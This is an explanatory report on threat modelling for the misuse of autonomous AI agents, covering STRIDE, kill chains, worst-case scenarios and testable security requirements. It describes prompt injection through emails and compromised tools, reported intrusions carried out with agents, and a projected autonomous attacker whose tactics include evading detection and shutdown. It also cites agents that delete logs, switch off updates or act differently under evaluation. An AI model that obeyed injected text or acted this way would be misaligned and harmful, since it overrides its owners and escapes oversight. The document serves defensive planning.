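# Threat modelling of autonomous agent misuse: from worst cases to defensive requirements

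## What is threat modelling, and what counts as misuse of an autonomous agent?

Threat modelling means working out, before an attack happens, who might attack a system, what they want, what they can do and how they would attack. Software engineers have done this in a structured way since the 1990s, for products such as operating systems and online shops. Defenders now also have to do it for autonomous agents, which are AI systems that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps, with little or no human direction between steps.

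Most current agents connect a large language model, a text-trained program that can write and plan in words, to outside tools, data sources and some form of memory. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, cybersecurity agencies from five countries describe agents as systems that can take an underspecified objective and make long-term plans for it. Both office workers and professional hackers can give an agent such an objective. Misuse means that a person or group deliberately uses an agent to cause harm. This could include fraud and harassment as well as hacking, but the methods below, and nearly all the evidence, come from computer security.

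NIST, the US standards agency, defines *threat modeling* in its glossary as a form of risk assessment that covers both the attack and the defence of a thing, whether one piece of data or a whole organisation's systems. In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, fifteen practitioners give a more practical description, in which a team should ask what it is building, what could go wrong, what it will do about that, and whether it did the job well enough.

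### The parts of a threat model

A threat model needs an asset worth protecting, an attacker, the attacker's capability, a path to the asset, and the harm that follows. Consider a small company that runs an agent with access to its email and to a shell, a text interface for running commands on a server. The asset is the customer records on that server. The attacker is a criminal who sells personal data. She can email anyone at the company and pay for a good AI model, but she has no password and cannot enter the building. Her path is to send an email that, when the agent reads it, gets the agent to take the records from the server and send them to her. The harm is fraud against the customers and any business the company loses as a result. If the attacker were a resentful employee instead, the path would be shorter, because the employee can already give the agent orders.

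A threat model is useless if it leaves the attacker's capability vague, because whether a system is secure depends on who is attacking it. *Using Abuse Case Models for Security Requirements Analysis* (McDermott and Fox, 1999) describes each attacker's resources, skills and objectives. McDermott and Fox were designing an online laboratory where students would practise attacks and defences, and they expected two kinds of outside intruder. The "Script Kiddie" is an amateur who works alone with other people's tools and will spend about 24 hours on a target. The "Nazgul" is a professional with an organisation's budget, the skill to design operating systems and ciphers, and up to 90 days. They argued that a 40-bit encryption key might be enough against the amateur but would not be enough against the professional.

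### STRIDE, the attack chain and ATT&CK

Three widely used aids help a team fill in the path and the harm. STRIDE is a checklist of what can go wrong with a design. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) wrote it for Microsoft's product teams in *The threats to our products*. The letters stand for spoofing (posing as someone else, for example by forging an email from the finance director), tampering with data, repudiation (acting in a way that nobody can later prove), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining powers one should not have). Kohnfelder and Garg define a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", with an undesirable effect on the system. This includes harm with no attacker behind it, which matters a good deal for agents.

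A checklist does not put events in order. An attack chain does: it sets out the stages an attacker must complete to reach a goal. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, wrote the best-known version at the defence company Lockheed Martin and named it the intrusion kill chain. It has seven stages:

1. Reconnaissance: choosing and studying a target.
2. Weaponization: preparing a malicious file.
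3. Delivery: getting the file to the target.
4. Exploitation: triggering the code inside it.
5. Installation: securing a lasting foothold.
6. Command and control: opening a channel back to the attacker.
7. Actions on objectives: taking or damaging what the attacker came for.

A spy might find an engineer's address on a conference website, email her a malicious document, and use it to get into her computer and then her files. The spy has to complete every stage, so Hutchins and his co-authors concluded that one effective defence at any stage stops the attack. An attacker with a previously unknown exploit may still fail because the defender recognises how it was delivered.

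MITRE ATT&CK is a more detailed public catalogue of attackers' behaviour, run since 2013 by the research organisation MITRE. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* distinguishes tactics, meaning why an attacker does something, from techniques, meaning how. For example, stealing login details is a tactic, and copying them from a computer's memory is one technique for it. The tactics have no fixed order because an intruder's aims change during an operation. MITRE revises the catalogue twice a year. According to its *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 version lists 15 tactics and 227 techniques for business networks and adds some techniques that rely on AI. MITRE draws mainly on public reports of incidents, so the catalogue best covers what attackers have already done.

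Teams can combine these aids. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024), then part of MITRE's foundation, published a process for adding ATT&CK to an existing method such as STRIDE. The process is built around the questions in the Threat Modeling Manifesto. One reason to use more than one aid is to avoid a common mistake listed in the Manifesto, which is focusing too much on adversaries, assets or techniques. The Manifesto also recommends representing the same system in several ways because no single view is ideal.

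### Describing what must not happen

Engineers often specify software through use cases, short accounts of something the system should do, such as letting a customer order goods. Security requirements fit this format badly because they are mostly about things that should never happen. In *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases*, Sindre and Opdahl inverted the format. A misuse case describes a function that the system should not allow, a completed sequence of actions that results in loss for the organisation or for someone who depends on it.

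The running example is an online shop where a crook obtains the operator's password. Using the template, an analyst states the worst outcome if she succeeds (she holds the operator's powers indefinitely and nobody catches her), the guarantee the owners want (she never gets those powers), and the conditions the misuse depends on. Here, the shop must let the operator log on over the network. A shop that forbids this blocks that route without needing a clever defence.

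Two of their observations apply to agents almost unchanged. Attackers can do much of their damage with a system's ordinary functions, so Sindre and Opdahl tell analysts to list those functions first and then look for misuse that includes them. An agent that copies a folder of customer records through its shell, for example, is using the shell as its makers intended. They also point out that the real cost of a feature includes guarding against the misuse it makes possible. Dropping the feature can therefore be the sensible choice, and the small company might reasonably ask whether its email agent needs a shell.

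McDermott and Fox's abuse cases are similar but have a stricter test of harm. Learning a secret key does not count as an abuse case until the intruder does something harmful with it, such as using it to read a message or posting the key on a public website. Each abuse case covers a family of possible interactions, because nobody knows beforehand where the flaws will be. Designers then try to "refute" it by showing, through argument or testing, that the attacker they described cannot complete it. McDermott and Fox suggest using a test team with the same skills and resources as that attacker.

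Sindre and Opdahl had tried their template on small examples and wanted an industrial trial. McDermott and Fox deliberately kept their models ambiguous and incomplete, and thought them unfit for work that needs high assurance. Neither pair measured whether systems designed this way suffer fewer break-ins. Still, both methods offer a useful way to write down an unwanted outcome before anyone has chosen a defence.

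A security requirement is a testable statement of what a system must do or prevent under stated assumptions about the attacker. A control is a measure, such as a filter, permission rule or alarm, that a team adopts to satisfy the requirement. As a rough guideline, Sindre and Opdahl treat the customer's wish that something should not happen as a requirement, and the means of preventing it as design. For the small company, a requirement might be "No email from outside can cause the agent to send customer records out of the company, even if the sender knows exactly how the agent works." A filter that scans outgoing mail for customer records is a control. Even if the filter worked perfectly, the company could still lose the records, because the agent can also upload a file through the shell. A team that had written down only "the agent must have an outgoing mail filter" would meet that requirement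 while the records could still leak this way.

### Misuse, hijacking and undirected attacks

A single agent with email and shell access can cause harms that look alike from outside but have very different origins.

Misuse begins with the person instructing the agent. For example, an employee might tell it to collect the customer records and send them to his private address. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance describes a similar insider, who asks a software-updating agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, even though the request comes from outside the privileged IT group. The remedy is to check, for every request, whether the person making it has the authority to do so. This check does not stop a criminal who runs her own agent against the company from abroad. The company does not control that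 agent, so it has to rely on its ordinary network defences and on the AI developer, which can filter requests, close accounts and train the model to refuse. Closing accounts does not stop a criminal who has downloaded a model and runs it on her own machines.

In a hijacking, an outsider takes control of someone else's agent, usually through text that the agent reads. For example, a stranger sends the company an email with instructions for the agent buried in it, and the agent follows them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Vetting users doesn't help, because everyone with authority over the agent is honest. The useful defences limit what incoming text can trigger, keep the agent's permissions narrow, and require a person to approve risky actions such as payments. In the agencies' scenario, an attacker compromises a minor tool connected to a procurement agent, gains the agent's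 broad access to finance systems, and alters contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look normal throughout because a trusted agent carried out every action.

An undirected attack is a harmful action that no person asked the agent to take. In an example close to one the agencies use, the owner tells the agent to keep the server running without interruption, and the agent switches off security updates because they require restarts. "Attack" is a strong word for a missed update, but it fits better when an agent breaks through somebody's access controls to finish an ordinary task. In both cases, there is no attacker to profile, deter or ban. The owner needs limits that hold whatever the goal, a record of what the agent does, and a way to stop it. Testing beforehand is of limited help because, as the agencies warn, agents may behave differently while they are being evaluated.

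The boundaries between these cases are not always clear. A stranger who hijacks the company's agent and uses it to attack a supplier is also misusing it, but the supplier will see only an attack from the company. If the customer records turn up at an outside address, the shell's log shows the same copy command whether an employee ordered it, instructions planted in an email triggered it, or the agent chose it unprompted. To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs the agent's instructions and everything it read, as well as a record of its actions.

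### Attacks on agents and attacks with them

Many published threat lists for agents cover only part of this. *Securing Agentic AI* (Narajala and Narayan, 2025) sets out nine threats to agents and maps them to STRIDE. One danger it discusses is that an attacker could plant false information in an agent's long-term memory, where it can influence decisions much later. The list is based mainly on theory, published literature and review by seven specialists, with little testing against live systems. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes ATLAS, MITRE's separate catalogue, as a knowledge base of tactics and techniques for attacking AI systems. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency, sorts attacks by the stage of the AI system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities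 and knowledge.

In these works, the AI system is mainly the target. When somebody misuses an agent to break into a hospital's network, the agent is part of the attacker's capability and the network is the asset. Advice on protecting an agent's memory is valuable against hijacking, but it does not help the hospital against an intruder whose agent is working as the intruder intends.

### What autonomy changes for a defender

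Older threat models make assumptions about human attackers, some of which seemed too obvious to justify. One is that attackers work at human speed. Hutchins and colleagues wrote that the malware of skilled intruders needed manual operation, with "hands on the keyboard" inside the victim's network. In their example, the same attacker tries in December, March and June, and the defenders add detections between attempts. An agent does not have to wait for a person between steps, so the interval between attempts could shrink from months to minutes.

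In McDermott and Fox's model, the amateur's 24 hours are one person's time. Agents can work in parallel, and some can create sub-agents for parts of a task, so a single operator can try many targets, or many routes into one target, at once. The operator can also buy some of the skill that separated the amateur from the professional. An argument that an attack is safe to ignore because it would take an expert three months therefore needs to be redone in terms of computing costs and access to models.

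Hutchins and colleagues held that intruders must reuse tools and infrastructure for an intrusion to be economical, and much of the defender's advantage in their kill chain model comes from recognising what is reused. If an agent can cheaply write a new tool for each victim, defenders have less to recognise. An agent can also read an error message and try another way where a fixed script would stop. The kill chain still applies, because the intruder must get through every stage, but blocking one route through a stage is no longer much evidence that the stage is closed.

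Research released around the Black Hat security conference in summer 2026 found that AI had increased the speed and scale of attacks but had not replaced the methods defenders already face (THE Journal, *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks*, 2026). That favours keeping ATT&CK and changing the assumptions about pace. In the AI developer Anthropic's own mapping of misuse to ATT&CK, however, an espionage campaign that the company disrupted in November 2025 received the maximum risk score of 100, although it used about as many techniques as medium-risk attackers did. It differed because the attackers had an agent link the stages together, so a defender who ranks attackers by counting their techniques would have ranked this one too low. The mapping covers 832 accounts banned over a year, according to Davison (2026) in *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled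 cyberthreats*, and includes only people whom one company caught on its own service.

Autonomous attacks can also be slow. In *Threat groups enhance cyberattack capabilities with AI*, Jones (2026) reported in September that state-linked and criminal hackers were using agentic tools to find victims and get past traditional defences. Most AI-driven attacks remain noisy, according to TechTarget's *AI attacks lack stealth* (2026), but some Chinese hackers now run slow, quiet ones to avoid detection. An agent can carry out a slow attack with little effort from its operator, and an alarm triggered only by inhuman speed will miss it.

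## How is a worst case for an autonomous agent built?

A worst case is a threat model for the most severe outcome that a defender considers plausible. Building one for an autonomous agent is hard because the agent could attack almost anything on a network, and its abilities change with each new model. The problem is broadest for AI developers, who have to consider what harm their model could help with before they know who will use it or against whom.

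The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes one method, drawing on discussions among the Forum's member AI developers. The method reuses the kill chain, ATT&CK and STRIDE, and adds an assessment of where AI would make a difference to the attacker.

### Writing the scenario

The analyst usually starts with the harm. For a regional water company, the worst plausible harm might be an intruder stopping the pumps that supply a city. The Frontier Model Forum recommends looking for such outcomes by studying past disasters, questioning experts and holding workshops for AI researchers and security specialists. One of its two examples of past disasters is the Morris Worm, a self-copying program that infected about a tenth of all internet-connected computers within 24 hours in 1988. The other is NotPetya, destructive malware released in 2017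 that spread far beyond its original target.

The analyst then writes a scenario that specifies the attacker, the weaknesses he exploits, his techniques, the stages of the attack and the likely damage. For the water company, the attacker could be a criminal who knows nothing about industrial equipment and gets into the office network with a stolen password. His agent finds a computer that links the office to the pump controls, gets past its login page and stops the pumps for three days. An engineer can point to the step in this scenario that would fail, which she couldn't do if the scenario said only "AI attacks the water supply".

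The analyst has to write down the assumptions the scenario depends on, including the attacker's aims, skills and resources, and which weaknesses are in scope. The water scenario, for example, assumes that the pump controls are connected to the office network, and it fails at its second step if they are not. A reader can check that assumption only if the analyst has stated it.

Next, the analyst looks for the points where AI would help. Uplift is the increase in an attacker's success, speed, scale or reach that comes from using AI. It matters most at a bottleneck, a stage that is costly or difficult for the attacker. The criminal in the example can buy a stolen password without AI, but he doesn't know how to recognise the computer that leads to the pumps. A developer would therefore want to know whether its model can supply that knowledge. Analysts can find such points through workshops and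 tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an attack stage by stage. Reports from companies that respond to break-ins also help, because they record which weaknesses attackers actually use.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests linking each scenario to evaluations, which test what a model can do, and gives the example of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. A high score on it is weak evidence that a model could find its way through a water company's network, and the Forum concedes that nobody has settled how test results translate into risk. Developers still need such a link because they use evaluations to decide when a model has crossed a capability threshold and needs stronger safeguards.

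Finally, the analyst has to update the scenario as new incidents, test results and security research appear. This includes its assumptions, which are easy to forget once a scenario has been in use for a year.

Developers' frameworks mostly consider how AI could help low-skilled attackers. They generally leave out the skilled, well-funded groups that could do the most damage, which is an important gap when building a worst case. The Frontier Model Forum also leaves open how to count uplift spread across many people. Ten thousand novices, each made slightly more capable by a model, could overwhelm defenders even if none of them could stop a city's pumps.

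### Three intrusions that anchor a scenario

Three intrusions from 2025 and early 2026 provide evidence about which parts of a worst-case scenario an agent can already carry out.

Anthropic (2025) reported in August that a cybercriminal had used Claude Code, its agent for writing and running software, to steal data from organisations in several countries and extort them. Anthropic tracks the operation as GTG-2002. The agent both advised the attacker and actively carried out operations against at least 17 organisations, according to *Cybercriminals Exploit Anthropic’s AI in Global Extortion Campaign* (Constantinescu, 2025). The victims, all targeted within one month, included healthcare providers, emergency services, religious institutions and government bodies. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that one person with an agent could now do work that might have needed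 a skilled team (quoted in OODA Loop, *vibe hacking is now a top ai threat*). An analyst can therefore no longer assume that a lone attacker will have only a few victims.

The following month Anthropic detected an espionage campaign, GTG-1002, and later gave it the highest risk score in its ATT&CK mapping. The company describes the campaign in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). According to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), the attackers used Claude Code against about 30 targets among large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into some of them. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimated that agents did 80–90% of the work.

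That estimate measures a share of the work, which is easy to mistake for a share of the difficulty. If people did the few steps that the agents could not manage, the campaign would have failed without those people. But an analyst shouldn't assume that agents will remain unreliable. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) regard invented findings as a rapidly fading weakness. They note that false AI-written reports flooded programmes that reward people for finding bugs in 2025, but by 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used piece of software, were receiving more reports of real vulnerabilities than before AI.

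The water scenario above closely follows the third case. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown intruder broke into multiple Mexican government organisations with the help of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. The company Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the intruder's material. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* covers the part that concerns a water and drainage utility in the Monterrey area, based on more than 350 files, most of them AI-written attack scripts.

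The intruder got into the utility's office network in January and told Claude to gather information about it. Although the intruder had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment, Claude recognised a server connected with the utility's industrial systems, judged it to be an important target, studied the manufacturer's documentation and tried a long list of likely passwords. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the intruder ever reached the control systems.

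Claude also wrote a 17,000-line program for use inside the victims' networks and kept repairing it as parts failed. In two days, Claude improved a separate program for controlling compromised machines from a basic version to professional quality. All this relied on publicly known techniques. The models contributed speed and the knowledge needed to recognise an industrial system.

The worst case changes one fact about this incident, so that a password works. Building a scenario from a near miss this way keeps most of it tied to evidence and shows which part is speculative. For the water company, that part is what happens after the login. Dragos, an industrial security firm, had not seen AI agents disrupt infrastructure in real attacks, and it judged that current models offered no new capabilities specific to industrial systems. An analyst who adds a three-day pump shutdown to the scenario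 needs other evidence for it.

The three cases share a bias with Anthropic's ATT&CK mapping, since they include only intruders whose activity a provider or an investigator noticed.

### Testing agents on simulated networks

Simulated networks, known as cyber ranges, let researchers test an entire attack without harming anyone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built one called The Last Ones. It imitates a small company's network and divides an attack into 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish the attack.

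AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of the range in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to finish the range, also in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI also tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts.

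These targets were easier to attack than a well-run company. The range had no defenders and lacked defensive tools that many networks have, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. The testers also gave the models network access at the start. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, but would not say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

A second range, Cooling Tower, is closer to the water company because it focuses on industrial control systems. Mythos Preview failed it in the April test, but it got stuck in the office-computing sections, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. This gives the last step of the water scenario some support, though only in a simulation.

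AISI then built harder ranges. On 1 December it announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had solved the hardest, Zero Energy. This range simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. The models received only an objective, to gain administrator control of the research part of the network. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

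*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

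The conditions still favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Automated protection ran on the computers, but no person or AI system responded to alarms. One Windows protection for stored credentials was off, and the network was small, with no real users or cloud services. A configuration mistake also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, so the result is weaker evidence about getting into a network than about moving around inside it. Other conditions held the models back, and Zorz notes that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could all improve the results.

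In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that evaluates models for security risks, tested the model on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of challenges rated "Hard", up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any rated "Elite". An analyst could treat the Elite challenges as a provisional limit on what an agent can do alone, but would have to test that limit again for GPT-6.2 Astra and later models.

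### The HACCA: a projected attacker

The worst cases that policy researchers discuss go well beyond these tests. One is the highly autonomous cyber-capable agent (HACCA), a projected AI system that could attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight. To meet the definition, it would have to match roughly ten experienced hackers working for several months with up to $1 million, about the level of a sophisticated criminal group. The researchers who defined the term in March 2026 tentatively expect such systems between 2028 and 2030.

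A HACCA would need offensive abilities, meaning that it could complete every stage of an attack and stay hidden in the victim's network. It would also need operational abilities, which keep the attacking organisation itself going. The kill chain mostly leaves these out, because Hutchins and colleagues could take it for granted that human intruders had somewhere to work and a way to pay their bills. The researchers describe five core tactics:

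1. Establish and maintain infrastructure: keep the agent running on suitable computers and networks.
2. Coordinate, command and control: let many copies of the agent divide up work and share what they learn.
3. Acquire compute and financial resources: obtain the processing power and money to continue or expand.
4. Evade detection and shutdown: avoid discovery and survive attempts to stop the operation.
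5. Adaptation and capability improvement: stay effective as defences change, and take on harder goals.

Zero Energy tested little of this. AISI provided the starting machine, and nobody tried to find the agents or shut them down. A model that can break into a hardened network in 15 hours may still be unable to support itself for a month. The operational tactics also give defenders more places to look for signs of an attack. For example, a cloud company might notice stolen computing power before the victim notices an intruder.

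How many of the five tactics matter depends on whether the agent is a tool or has become an independent attacker. When a criminal group or intelligence service directs a HACCA, people can rent and pay for the servers and restart the agent if somebody shuts it down. This work leaves traces that could identify them, so they have a reason to hand more of it to the agent. Such an operation is large-scale misuse, and many of the usual responses to an attacker still apply. Police can arrest the operators, governments can threaten retaliation, and a victim can at least guess what the attackers want.

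A HACCA becomes an attacker in its own right if its operators can no longer direct it or shut it down. They could lose control if the agent pursues a goal they never intended, an outsider hijacks it, or many agents interact in ways nobody predicted. The agent would then need all five tactics to keep going, and arrests or threats of retaliation might achieve nothing. Human-run attacks have already gone further than their makers intended. Stuxnet, malware aimed at Iranian nuclear facilities, also infected computers in several other countries.

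The researchers consider this loss of control unlikely for early HACCAs, because the agent would have to support itself while people tried to stop it. It therefore belongs in a separate scenario. An analyst who combines the two scenarios ends up with an agent that has a spy agency's motives but not its support, and cannot tell whether diplomacy, policing or better shutdown methods would help.

### Why the worst case needs a bound

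Without a limit on the attacker, the analyst can always make the worst case worse by giving the agent another unknown vulnerability, another thousand copies or an accomplice in the control room. Eventually no defence works, and the exercise stops being useful because nobody can tell a good design from a bad one.

The research organisation RAND provides a scale for setting the limit. It has five levels of operational capacity, based on what an attacker can devote to one operation:

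| Level | Typical operation | People, up to | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempt over several days | 1 | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Opportunistic attack by a professional over several weeks | 1 | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Operation by a criminal syndicate or insider | 10 | $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operation by a capable state | 100 | $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 | $1 billion |

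The scale grades attackers, as McDermott and Fox's categories of amateur and professional do, but it has more levels. The HACCA definition starts at OC3, where attacks turn from opportunistic break-ins into campaigns that can last months. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, a major US fuel pipeline, was at this level.

Agents make an attacker's budget a less reliable guide to skill. A median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $168, well within the $1,000 budget assumed for an amateur. But AISI had access to the model without its safeguards, which an amateur would not have, so the result does not mean that any amateur can now break into a hardened network. Besides headcount and money, the analyst therefore has to state which model the attacker has, whether its guardrails work, and how much computing power the attacker can buy.

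The nuclear industry has long set such a limit formally through a design basis threat, which describes the attacker that a facility must be built to withstand. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's version for power plants includes a well-trained armed group, help from an insider, vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The owner must protect the plant against that attacker, and inspectors can stage mock assaults to test the guards. US rules do not require the owner to design the plant to withstand an attack by an enemy state, because defending the country is the government's job.

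The limit also determines who is responsible for threats beyond it. The water company could prepare for an OC3 criminal group that has one employee's stolen password and the best publicly available model, with or without working guardrails. It could leave an OC5 operation by a foreign state to the national authorities. It should then tell them so, because otherwise each side may leave the risk to the other, which is worse than one of them openly accepting it.

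Different organisations need different limits. A dental practice can reasonably stop at OC2, but a company that supplies water to a million people needs a higher limit. It is tempting for an organisation to choose the attacker it can already afford to stop. A regulator can counter this by setting the limit for a whole industry according to the harm a failure would cause, as regulators do for nuclear plants.

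Any limit on the scenario that is based on what agents can do also needs an expiry date. In April 2026 a defender could have cited AISI's uncertainty about well-defended systems to justify leaving out autonomous attacks on hardened networks, but that exclusion would have looked sensible for less than eight months.

### Does worst-case planning take money from ordinary defence?

A hospital with unpatched computers might reasonably object to spending anything on defence against a projected super-hacker. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises the country on cyber defence, has published a good deal of evidence that supports this objection. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) addressed attacks by agents that criminals had adapted from security-testing software. The agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin's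 *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). But the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and established good practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency saw.

Even the models' more alarming escapes have mostly been unsophisticated. During security evaluations in summer 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. If such means are enough, money spent on countering a HACCA could have been spent on finding exposed login details.

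This objection is strong, but it assumes that the two kinds of spending are mostly separate, when they often overlap. The worst case for the water company begins with a stolen password and continues through a weak login page. Fixing these weaknesses helps against the least capable criminal as well as the most capable agent. The competition for money is over measures that help mainly in a severe attack, such as keeping enough trained staff to run the pumps by hand for a month.

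The choice can depend on the estimated chance of a shutdown, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose ordinary break-ins have a 20% chance of happening each year and cost the company $2 million. A patching programme that prevents 80% of that loss saves an average of 0.20 × $2 million × 0.80, or $320,000 a year. Suppose also that a shutdown of the pumps has a 1% chance of happening each year and costs $50 million, and that preparing for manual operation would halve the damage. This preparation saves an average of 0.01 × $50 million × 0.50, or $250,000 a year. If both measures cost the same, patching is the better choice, but if the chance of a shutdown is 2%, preparing for manual operation saves $500,000 a year and should come first.

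Nobody knows whether the right figure for such a company is 1% or 2%, and past incidents are a poor guide when agents are improving this quickly. A week after its post about familiar weaknesses, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), in which Peter Haigh wrote that progress in AI changes the risk calculation for all organisations. The two posts are compatible because current attacks can be ordinary while the chance of a severe one rises. Preparations such as rebuilding a network or training staff take longer than the months between new models.

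For most organisations, the objection is right about what to spend money on first. A hospital that has not patched its computers should do so before it worries about HACCAs, and patching will also make it somewhat safer from them. The objection is much weaker for companies whose failure would harm many people beyond their customers and shareholders, because most of that damage would not appear in the companies' accounts. It is weaker still for governments and AI developers, because they can work out a worst case once and share it with thousands of hospitals and water companies that could never afford to do it themselves.

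## How does a scenario become a requirement that a tool can be tested against?

An engineer can't build or test a defence from a worst-case scenario alone. "A criminal uses an agent to shut down the hospital" leaves open which system should stop him, at what point, how fast and how reliably. An analyst can settle these questions in seven steps:

1. Name the loss.
2. State what the attacker can do.
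3. List the stages of the attack.
4. Ask at each stage what would make the attack fail.
5. Write the answer as a measurable requirement.
6. Choose a test.
7. Record the assumption that the requirement depends on.

The steps draw on security requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with what a system must do to be secure. The example throughout is an invented regional hospital with 2,000 computers and 2,000 staff accounts. A criminal who rents an agent wants to encrypt the hospital's records and demand a ransom. All figures for the hospital are illustrative.

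### The loss and the attacker

*Security Requirements Engineering* (Haley, Laney and colleagues, 2008) describes a threat as an action on an asset that causes harm. For example, somebody erases a company's customer records and the company loses revenue. The security goal is to prevent the erasure. For the hospital, the action is locking staff out of the medication records, and the harm is that patients get the wrong dose or none. The nurses say they can work safely from paper for four hours, so the goal is to prevent a lockout longer than that.

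An analyst can usually assess harm without knowing who the attacker is, because the attacker's gain and the victim's loss may be largely unrelated. Haley and colleagues mention Robert Morris, who gained far less from his 1988 worm than its victims lost. The attacker matters more when judging what is likely. Van Lamsweerde's *Elaborating Security Requirements by Construction of Intentional Anti-Models*, which describes a related method, uses the example of an air traffic system that helps aircraft avoid hitting the ground. An analyst who has terrorists in mind would not dismiss the possibility of several planes crashing into neighbouring buildings at almost the same time, as an analyst who thinks only about accidents could.

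The hospital assumes that the criminal has $10,000 and one weekend. He knows staff names but has no password and no accomplice inside. His agent runs on a model that doesn't refuse to help, and it can make 100 attempts to get in. After taking over one computer, it needs at least ten minutes to take over another.

### What would make each stage fail

The agent has to log in as a member of staff, take over an office computer, spread to others, gain administrator privileges, and encrypt the medication records and their backups. The analyst looks at each stage from the criminal's point of view to find out what could stop the agent.

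Van Lamsweerde does this by negating the defender's goal. In his example of an online bank, the goal is that no unauthorised person knows both an account number and its PIN. The negation is an "anti-goal" that an attacker wants to achieve. The analyst asks who would want it, why, and how they could achieve it, then asks "how" of each answer until every branch ends in either something the attacker can do alone or a weakness of the system.

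A thief can search for a matching account number and PIN in two ways. He may know an account number and search for the PIN, which the bank can stop by allowing only three tries. He may also pick a PIN and search for an account that it fits. A limit on tries per account doesn't prevent this, so the bank must also limit how often anyone can check account numbers against a PIN. Other researchers had reported a real attack that matched this second, less obvious one.

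The hospital's login page has the same problem. A limit of three tries per account still allows the agent 6,000 tries across 2,000 accounts, so the hospital also needs a limit on failed logins across all accounts.

The later stages can fail in other ways. The agent can't spread if the office computer has no route to other computers, or if somebody disconnects that computer in time. Encrypting the records doesn't cause the loss if the hospital can restore them within four hours from a copy that the agent can't reach. A hospital that relies on the copy accepts that the intrusion may succeed and prevents only the harm.

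Haley and colleagues allow the people responsible to agree on detection or recovery as a substitute when prevention is impossible or too expensive. They should keep the original requirement on file, because the substitute may need to change if the original does. Each substitute can also add something new to protect. The hospital now has to defend its spare copy and the people who manage it, which requires another round of analysis.

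Van Lamsweerde does not specify when this cycle of attack and countermeasure should end. The hospital can stop once every remaining attack would require an accomplice, or more money or time than the assumed criminal has.

### A requirement that can fail

A requirement such as "prevent the agent from spreading" is usually impossible to verify, because a tester would have to show that no counterexample exists. Haley and colleagues instead write requirements as constraints on what the system does, for example that it provides personnel information only to the human resources department. A tester can then set up a situation and check whether the system behaves correctly.

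Haley and colleagues applied the method to a British air traffic control project, where the first version of the requirements said that aircraft positions should be "accurate" and "timely". The air traffic service already required an aircraft to be within 300 metres of its reported position, and a new report to arrive within 4 to 6 seconds of the last one. But a number alone isn't enough. They criticise another researcher's example, which asks for 99.99 percent protection against "unsophisticated attack", because it is unclear what either term means.

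For the hospital, a vague requirement might be:

> The hospital must promptly detect and contain sophisticated AI-driven attacks.

Almost any product could meet that. A testable version would be:

> When an intruder using one ordinary staff account takes over an office computer, the system shall stop that computer from connecting to other office computers within ten minutes, at any hour, in at least 95% of attempts.

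To test the requirement as worded, authorised testers give an agent a staff account on an office computer, start a clock and record whether the system succeeds. If its true success rate were only 95%, it would get through 59 runs without a failure less than 5% of the time, since 0.95^59 is about 0.048. Fifty-nine clean runs are therefore reasonable evidence that the true rate is higher than 95%. Five clean runs in a sales demonstration are too few, because a system that fails one time in ten would pass all five 59% of the time.

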